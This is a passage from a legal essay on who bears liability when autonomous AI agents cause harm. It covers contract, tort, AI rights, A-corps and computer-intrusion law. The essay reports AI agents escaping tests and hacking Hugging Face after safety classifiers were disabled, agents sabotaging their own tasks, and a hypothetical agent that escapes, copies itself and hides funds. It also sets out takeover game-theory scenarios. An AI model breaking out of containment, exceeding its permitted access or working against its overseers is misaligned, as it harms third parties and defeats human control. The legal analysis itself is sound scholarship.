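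Treating an AI agent as a tool can be harsher on users than agency law, because users lose the argument, open to a principal, that the legal agent had no authority. The drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset limits. They foresaw that AI might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and said that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. A judge could cite that comment today in favour of a user whose agent had ignored its instructions, but it does not specify how far the protection should go.

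Suppose an agent disobeys its operator and rents $200,000 worth of servers through the operator's account with a cloud company. Under the Act, the order would probably count as the operator's own. If the agent had instead used a password stolen from a stranger, the stranger would owe nothing. The Act attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of that person's own programs but not of someone else's. The cloud company would have to find out who was running the agent.

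The Act does let people cancel some contracts made by mistake. If a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 and the seller's website offers no chance to correct it, he can cancel the contract, provided he reports the error promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum reads this rule as also covering purchases that people's own AI agents make. But the official commentary limits the rule to a human's own error in dealing with another person's program, and leaves a program's errors mainly to the general law of mistake. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, which covers software licences and similar contracts, is more flexible. It lets a court grant relief if a deal between two programs resulted from "electronic mistake".

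### Whose knowledge counts

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, says that automation introduces a "disconnect" between the parties and their contract. This makes the law of mistake hard to apply, because a court normally asks what each side knew when they agreed. The most important decision so far is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and the exchange ran out of normal offers. Its software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, a trader whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In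 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of unilateral mistake, which is a mistake by one party that the other knows about or, in some cases, ought to know about. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the majority examined the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from this. It found neither, because he had chosen the price to keep the software running in unusual conditions. The majority added that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades, and B2C2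 won its contract claim.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and the answer was in an email that B2C2's programmer sent Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's method depended on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. The judges could therefore trace the price back to the man who had chosen it. When an agent is built on a language model, nobody chooses its prices in this sense, since the developer trained the model for many kinds of tasks and the user may have told it only to get a good deal. Mance's test would work better for such agents because it doesn't depend on how the software reached its decision.

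American law is closer to Mance's view. Under the Second Restatement of Contracts, a party can escape a contract because of its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake matters enough, the party did not bear the risk of it, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. In *Donovan v RRL* (2001), a newspaper had advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's highest court let the dealer out of the sale even though the buyer had not known of the error.

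A shop that sells eggs to everyone at the same high price has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the user will probably have to pay. It would have reason to if an agent ordered 1,000 dozen for a small flat. But sellers will argue that anyone who delegates shopping to a system known to make errors has accepted the risk, and the Act's comparison with a tool supports that argument. The parties may also struggle to prove what happened. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published by the arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR, raises the possibility that nobody will be able to explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority.

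### Promises by chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger whose grandmother had died had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, and a page linked in the reply gave the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

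In *Moffatt*, the passenger won in tort, for negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. People often miscite the case as holding the airline to the chatbot's offer. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case. The ruling also comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced.

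A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI system about university admissions, and it invented a campus, promised ¥100,000 if it turned out to be wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there. The court dismissed the claim, and the judgment is now final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. Sixth Tone reports that the court dismissed it because the system could not make legally binding statements of its own and the developer had not authorised it to make them on the company's behalf.

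Apparent authority would explain both outcomes, though neither court relied on it. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions invites them to believe the chatbot's answers about fares, whereas a developer that offers a general chatbot to the public does not lead a sensible person to think it can commit the company's money.

### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Once two companies have a contract, its terms may matter more to them than any rule of tort. In a warranty disclaimer, the seller states that it does not promise the product will work. A cap limits the damages one party can recover from the other, often to the fees for the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from specified claims, usually ones brought by outsiders.

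Suppose a delivery company pays a developer $200,000 a year for an AI agent, with liability capped at one year's fees. If the agent wipes the company's records and causes a $5 million loss, the company can recover at most $200,000. If the agent also damages a supplier's computers, the cap does not bind the supplier, which can sue for its full loss. If the supplier sues the delivery company and wins, the delivery company will want an indemnity from the developer. But an indemnity covers only the claims specified in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims, which would not cover the damaged computers. Some contracts instead require the customer to indemnify the developer.

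Ball makes the best case for leaving these matters to the parties. He argues in Hyperdimensional that contract is the best way for companies that deal with each other to divide foreseeable harms. A florist and a hospital may use the same agent, but its mistakes could be far more expensive at the hospital, so the developer can charge the hospital more or accept less of the risk. Ball imagines AI systems estimating the risks of each use and negotiating terms to match. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers that took part would gain protection from tort claims. He thinks customers would get more reliable compensation than they do from lawsuits, in which a few lucky plaintiffs win large sums.

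This argument works only if both parties understand the risk. A developer may know that its agents have escaped from tests, while the hospital knows only what the developer has disclosed. Ball would therefore require developers to publish basic information about their models' reliability and security. He also accepts that consumers have little power to negotiate software terms today.

Outside evaluators need contracts of this kind too. In the incident that Meta blamed on its testing company, Irregular, the contract between the two could determine which of them ultimately paid the victim. A small testing company may refuse dangerous work unless the developer indemnifies it. A contract that puts the loss on the evaluator does little for the developer if the evaluator cannot pay, because the victim can still pursue the developer for its own negligence.

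Courts do not enforce every contractual limit on liability. California law bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw* (2025) the state's highest court held that the rule also applies to caps on damages. A customer harmed by an AI agent that had knowingly ignored its instructions would argue that the injury was wilful. The developer would answer that no person had intended it, and a judge would have to decide whether an AI system's apparent intention could make a cap unenforceable.

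### The stranger who signed nothing

Someone harmed by an escaped agent usually has no contract with its developer, but Ball suggests that contracts between developers and customers could provide for compensating third parties. A reader of his essay replied that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what she could recover without a contract. If tort law gave her nothing, the developer and its customer would save money by leaving her out of theirs. Ball's tort shield would therefore remove her main source of bargaining power, unless lawmakers also required the contract to compensate her properly. Ball does not claim that his system would handle catastrophes, such as a pandemic accidentally caused by a drug company's AI-assisted research.

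OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, so Hugging Face might have a claim for breach of contract. Such a claim could be valuable, because a company that breaks a contract is generally liable even if it took reasonable care, and contract law routinely compensates financial loss. If Hugging Face's terms forbade customers to break into its systems, it could argue that OpenAI had breached those terms through its agents. OpenAI would reply that it had only promised to use its own account properly, and that the attack had nothing to do with that account. Any cap on liability in the terms could also limit the damages. Courts seem open to such claims. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), an August 2026 ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over a shopping agent left room for retailers to enforce their website terms.

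### Safety commitments as promises

Developers also publish commitments about how they will test and contain their models, and a public announcement can be a binding promise. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), a company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. An English court made it pay because a customer had accepted the offer by doing what the advertisement asked.

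A safety policy does not normally require the reader to do anything, so it looks more like the privacy policy in the *Northwest Airlines* litigation of 2004. The airline had given passenger records to the government despite a statement on its website about protecting customers' information. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim, partly because general statements of policy are not usually contracts and partly because the passengers did not claim to have read the privacy policy.

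American courts can also enforce a promise if someone reasonably relied on it and injustice would otherwise result. A hospital that bought an agent because the developer had promised to report any escapes might be able to enforce that promise. Hugging Face would have to show that it had acted differently because of OpenAI's commitments, such as by spending less on security, which seems unlikely.

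A stranger might do better if the developer had made the promise in a contract with a customer or a government, since the law sometimes lets the intended beneficiary of a contract enforce it. But courts hesitate when the beneficiaries could be anyone. In *Moch v Rensselaer Water* (1928), a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to supply enough pressure to the hydrants, as its contract with the city required. New York's highest court did not let the warehouse owner sue the water company.

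Published commitments are more useful as evidence. A jury in a negligence case can consider that a company broke its own safety rules, though a breach alone does not prove carelessness, and a state may be able to challenge a false safety statement as a deceptive practice. Both risks give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A large customer could insist that its contract include the developer's safety policy, along with rights to be told about escapes and to cancel. People outside the contract could enforce the policy only if the contract was meant to benefit them, and neither company has much reason to agree to that.

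## Giving AI systems legal duties and rights of their own

All the approaches so far make a person or company pay for what an AI system does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that this will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. The person behind an agent may be dead, broke, abroad or impossible to find. Even a careful and solvent owner often cannot predict what an agent will do, and checking every step would cost more than the agent is worth.

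They compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. The law may hold Wal-Mart liable if it encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it, but it would be strange if nobody could punish the employee, who knows his own plans and can simply decide not to carry them out. They think penalties could also work on AI agents, whether or not they are conscious, because agents pursue goals and change their methods when those methods become less useful.

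Giving AI agents legal duties and rights only works if they care about what the law can take away. Some of the agents in the July attack ruined their own tasks to help the group's research, and it is hard to say what fine would have deterred them.

### The game between humans and a misaligned AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort. They argue that an AI whose goals differ from ours would be less likely to attack us if it had these rights, not that AI systems deserve them.

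The argument concerns AI systems of roughly human ability, which might escape control but could not be sure of winning a fight. Under current law, such a system is property. If it shares only some of its owner's goals, the owner will want to delete or retrain it, and the state will back the owner. The AI will want to prevent this because either would stop it from achieving its current goals.

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity and the AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. In each cell of this table, the AI's payoff comes first:

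| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If it expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side could gain by changing only its own.

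Legal duties alone would not help in this model, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down might help, but only with some payoffs. Humans would still exploit the AI but would have to leave it something. The AI would need more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and humans would need to keep more than 3,000 for exploiting it to be worthwhile. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, humans can give up 1,500 and keep 3,500, but 3,999 is too little to meet both conditions. Humans would also have a continuing reason to break the promise, since keeping it costs them money.

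### Trade as an alternative to attack

Humans and AI systems could not rely on a peace treaty, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But they could enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and tort rights so that nobody could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

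Corporations already have all these rights. But Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private, because such rights could make the systems suddenly more powerful or leave humans unsure how powerful they are.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. The payoffs in the bottom right of the table therefore rise from 3,000 to more than 5,000 each, and neither side gains by attacking a partner it expects to keep trading.

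Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This is encouraging, but unlike either group, AI systems could copy themselves and might expect to outgrow their need for their trading partners.

An AI that was better than people at everything might still trade with them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 from legal work in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But human safety would depend on which resource was scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people also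 need to live, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

### Whether the reasoning holds

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after the AI gets its rights. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and zero by trading. They reply that trade would yield so much more that rational players should choose it, and that granting the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

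The more trade is worth, the less trust this requires. If trade is worth a total of 6,000 to each side, trading is the AI's better choice only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9%.

Timing is a bigger problem, because an attack brings its gains at once while the gains from trade arrive slowly. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculation and say that including it would, in general, only mean more trades before cooperation won. But if the players value each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades will reach 5,000. Cooperation can win only if this discount is no more than 0.06% per trade. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if the players trade daily, but if they trade once a year, a player that discounts the future by even 1% a year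 would attack. Trades worth 300 each would raise the limit to 6% per trade.

The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned. An AI could actually keep its past earnings, so it would compare the gains from an attack with the gains from future trades. A long record of honest dealing would not by itself make an attack unprofitable. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack then, and so would want to attack even earlier to avoid being second. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation needs an open-ended future.

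The payoffs are only illustrative, so these problems do not refute the proposal, but they limit it to cases in which both sides expect a long and profitable relationship. That excludes an AI whose developer plans to replace it in six months.

### Which AI did it

A court that wanted to punish an AI system would first have to decide what counts as one. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

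Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of "thin" identity from that of "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to the person or company behind it, which is enough for the forms of liability discussed so far. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. Knowing the underlying model is not enough to identify these units, because two copies of one model may work for rival companies, while agents built on different models may work together.

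They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. Now suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can take it. The law has to treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one.

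In the Hugging Face case, deleting the research model would have punished agents that took no part in the attack and spared attackers that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Penalising each attacker separately would have achieved little once its run was over.

The same uncertainty affects promises made to AI systems. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, partly to reduce the models' resistance to being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will not reassure an agent whose goals are specific to one task or conversation.

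### A corporation run by AI systems

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it was done with the certificate. Since the law would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, the certificate would lead back to a person.

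Arbel and colleagues expect the assets to solve the harder problem of thick identity. An AI manager that needs the A-corp's computing power for its own goals will avoid sharing control with agents that might waste or steal that power. A-corps that trust the wrong agents will run out of money and disappear. The survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, so a court could influence them by taking their assets. An A-corp that had to pay for breaking into a stranger's servers would have less computing power left, so it would take precautions even if none of its AI systems cared about the law.

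This is plausible for ordinary business disputes, but competition would also reward an A-corp that broke the law without getting caught. An A-corp with $2 million would have no financial reason to care about the last $48 million of a $50 million accident.

A developer could shield itself from liability by putting its riskiest agents into an A-corp with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues say the owners could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That sounds like a negligence standard, so a victim could still lose a case against a careful owner. A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring each A-corp to carry insurance, or by keeping the developer liable as well.

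The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would make crime easier to trace. If some A-corps moved to countries with weak rules, governments could still control those companies' access to American customers and computing power.

An A-corp would be a legal person, but the AI systems running it would not be. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects. They distinguish the personhood of corporations, which the law creates and can abolish, from that of human beings, which the law only recognises. Much of the alarm about AI personhood concerns the human kind, but an A-corp would have the corporate kind.

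Lawmakers have shown little enthusiasm for giving AI systems legal duties or rights. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to make them so. The Law Commission for England and Wales raised legal personality for AI as a radical option in a July 2025 discussion paper but did not recommend it. Its later proposal to treat AI systems as products would keep responsibility with companies.

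### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights. It argues that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. An agent that was loyal to its user and indifferent to the law would be an ideal henchman, since it would not fear prison. The law could impose duties on such agents without making them legal persons.

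This version avoids several of the problems above because it relies on how developers train their agents and on which agents people may use. Nobody has to find a penalty that an AI would fear or decide which copy to fine. It also avoids the objection that threats cannot deter an AI that already expects to be shut down.

But legal duties would prevent harm only if developers knew how to make agents obey them. OpenAI's written rules did not stop the July attack, and a legal duty would probably have done no better. A duty would have been more useful to Hugging Face afterwards, because the agents' breach could have counted as the wrong that vicarious liability requires. A legislature could also make developers prove that their agents reliably obey the law before using them, which would prevent more harm than imposing duties on the agents.

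### More power for the AI, and less for its owner

The most serious objection to letting AI systems own property is that they could spend it on becoming more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would rarely make things worse. Humans could still control a weak enough system if it had rights, and a system strong enough to overpower humanity would do so with or without them. Of the stronger system, they write, "We are dead either way." For systems between these extremes, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

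They do see one dangerous case, in which a moderately powerful AI uses its earnings to become so strong that it no longer fears humans or needs to trade with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to get human approval before improving itself, stay out of politics and the arms trade, and keep records of how it used its computing power. A regulator could fine it for small violations and bar it from some kinds of business for larger ones.

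This reply depends on the claim that the AI would otherwise have attacked. If the AI would have judged an attack too risky, or its developer could have contained it, the rights would only have given money to a system that was under control. Salib and Goldstein would say that such a system is too weak for the money to matter, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which systems are weak. They consider today's AI systems weak because humans can switch them off, so even on their view, rights for the July agents would have done little for safety.

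Rights could also hinder a recall. If an AI could sue anyone who intentionally destroyed it, a developer that withdrew a dangerous model might commit a tort against it. Salib and Goldstein add that rights to contract and property would need some due process protection, which usually means a fair hearing before the state takes something away. A hearing that lasted weeks would be too slow to contain an AI that could copy itself in minutes.

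In *North American Cold Storage v Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A statute on AI rights could likewise allow immediate shutdown in an emergency, with a right to sue afterwards. But the more easily humans could use that power, the less an AI would trust its rights, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on that trust.

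### A system that belongs to nobody

California knew whom to sue over the July attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) asks what would happen if an agent had no owner. Lopez, who founded the advocacy group AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent named Lucy that somebody starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. Lucy moves money into a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and perhaps keeps copying itself. Nobody has documented such a system, though Lopez sees no technical barrier to one.

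Existing law could still apply to Lucy if someone could trace it. Whoever trained or started it might be liable for negligence, and a statute modelled on the Animals Act could keep the last operator liable after Lucy escapes. There is a gap when nobody can trace Lucy, when the operator was careful, or when the operator is a teenager with no money.

A court could still act against Lucy's property without treating Lucy as a person. In an action *in rem*, the court decides what happens to an object, and its ruling binds everyone with an interest in it, even if the owner is unknown. Alexander and colleagues mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which nobody thought the wine was at fault. With suitable legislation, a government could use such an action to seize Lucy's funds at a cryptocurrency exchange and pay its victims. A court could also order the hosting company to shut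 down the server. These measures would not reach a wallet whose key only Lucy had, or copies of Lucy in countries that ignored the order.

It may be easier to limit what untraceable agents can do in the first place. Lopez describes the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November 2026 to let people check who is behind an AI agent, much as the domain name system helps them do for websites. Lucy would have no reason to register, but banks and hosting companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. A-corp certificates could serve the same purpose, and Lucy could not legally get one because every A-corp needs a human owner.

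Salib and Goldstein's approach is the only one that would give Lucy a reason to come forward. In exchange for obeying the law and opening its records, Lucy could keep its property and enforce its contracts. But if escaped systems could gain rights this way, systems still under control would have more reason to escape. Granting the same rights to every capable system would remove that incentive, but developers would then have to bargain with systems they now own.

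## Computer-intrusion statutes when no human ordered the intrusion

Breaking into someone else's computer is already illegal, whereas legal duties for AI systems would need new legislation. Most of the escapes that developers disclosed in 2026 were break-ins, and the first plaintiff to sue over one relied on an anti-hacking law. The two laws that matter most in the Hugging Face case are the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of the state's Penal Code. Both create crimes and allow victims to sue.

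Hugging Face's losses fit these laws well. A company suing under the CFAA typically needs a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, a requirement that Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* lists along with intentional access. The loss can include the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring the affected systems, so Hugging Face could claim for its forensic specialists and rebuilt machines without first arguing about whether the law compensates purely financial loss. It would have much more trouble with the mental element, the knowledge or intent that the law requires of the defendant.

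### Intending the break-in

The CFAA makes it unlawful to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee wrote that the conduct had to be the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI wanted its agents to break into only the test programs it had set up for that purpose. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at the company wanted them to break into Hugging Face.

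The closest precedent is *United States v Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed machines around the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the prosecution had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorization, but not that he intended the damage. Losing control of the program was no defense because he had intended the break-ins. OpenAI, by contrast, lost control before the break-in and did not intend it.

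Hugging Face might argue that a company intends whatever it knows is practically certain to happen, which is how American tort law usually defines intent. That argument would require someone at OpenAI to have been nearly sure, before the tests resumed on 7 July, that agents would enter other people's systems, and the known facts don't show this. Hugging Face also couldn't sue under the CFAA over a badly built model or sandbox, because Congress excluded claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

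Section 502 is a little easier to violate, though carelessness alone violates neither law. The section covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer, and a company can knowingly cause something it doesn't want. If OpenAI's staff had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them carry on out of curiosity, the company would probably have violated section 502 even though nobody there had planned an attack.

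British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not apply to a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

### A shopping agent and an escaped agent

The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent considered an agent that did what its users asked. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose AI Assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. She could draw on *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016), in which the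 Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could shut out a company even if users had willingly shared their passwords with it.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon v Perplexity*. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity's customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The ruling depended on how Perplexity's Assistant works. The judges explained, in a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), that the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

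The judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. Amazon's claim under section 502 had the same weakness, since the judges again looked for the person who accessed the site or caused the access. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues.

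This reasoning would help Hugging Face prove that OpenAI accessed its systems. OpenAI started the agents and ran them for its own purposes, with no customer involved. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was using it. But a tool cannot know or intend anything, so METR's evidence that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical might not count. Hugging Face would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the required state of mind. Amazon did not have that problem, because the customers knew they were shopping on its site.

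The Act could leave a wider gap when an agent escapes while working for a customer. Suppose a customer asks for a cheap flight, and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system to get one. If the agent counts as the customer's tool, she accessed the system, but not intentionally. The developer didn't intend the access either and may not have accessed anything, so it is possible that nobody violated the Act.

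The Ninth Circuit said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it acknowledged that more autonomous designs might present different facts, according to the legal technology company HaystackID. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will look more closely at how much an AI provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough could count as the one accessing the site, but Goldman says no one can currently tell how much is enough, and he expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

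### The defence that California abolished

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, created by Assembly Bill 316, prevents a developer in this position from defending itself by blaming the AI. The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

*California AB 316* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It provides that "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and defendants may not assert this. They can still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. The bill's definition of AI is broad enough to cover any AI agent, since it includes machine-based systems, whatever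 their degree of autonomy, that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments.

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent wipes a supplier's database. The company cannot argue that the agent alone is responsible because it made its own decision. The company can still argue that a disgruntled employee of the supplier deleted the data, that no reasonable company would have foreseen the accident, or that the supplier was careless to leave the database unprotected. If the supplier sues for negligence, it must still prove that the delivery company was careless.

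The section therefore changes the law less than its wording might suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won by blaming an AI system's autonomy, and its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. The committee stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims. Two business groups worried that courts might exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done. The Senate later amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence would remain available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025).

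In a hacking case, the section raises a question about the mental element. A plaintiff could argue that "nobody here knew" is just another way of saying "the AI did it by itself". The text gives this argument some support, because a denial of knowledge is not strictly an "affirmative defense" and so is not on the list of what defendants may still argue. But section 502 requires the plaintiff to prove knowledge, and the committee said that defendants could still rebut the plaintiff's evidence. A judge is unlikely to conclude that the legislature removed the mental element from a criminal statute without saying so.

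Section 1714.46 may matter more when a developer claims that its model's independent choice broke the chain of causation, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does. It could also weaken the argument that a misaligned model acted outside its assigned work, as an employee does on a "frolic of his own". Judges would have to distinguish these arguments from the causation evidence that the section still allows. The section would not govern a CFAA claim, because federal law determines the defences to a federal claim.

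### The first lawsuit over the July attack

Hugging Face did not sue, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it. According to California Political Review, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO that he decided it was important that "somebody do it" after Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

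LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST relies heavily on OpenAI's own account of testing its agents without the classifiers meant to stop high-risk hacking. LASST also alleges that OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended and did not supervise them carefully once the classifiers were off. As evidence that the problem will recur, LASST lists other attacks, including one in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "a serious incident" but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

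The two sides will probably disagree more about what anyone knew than about what the agents did. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The allegation about the agents' knowledge is the more original one. METR's review supports it as a description of their behaviour, but LASST needs a court to treat an AI system's knowledge as OpenAI's. The Ninth Circuit's view of agents as tools makes that harder but doesn't rule it out, because California's courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law. LASST can cite section 1714.46 as a sign that the legislature wants companies to be responsible for what their AI systems do, but that section only takes a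 defence away from OpenAI, and LASST would still have to prove knowledge.

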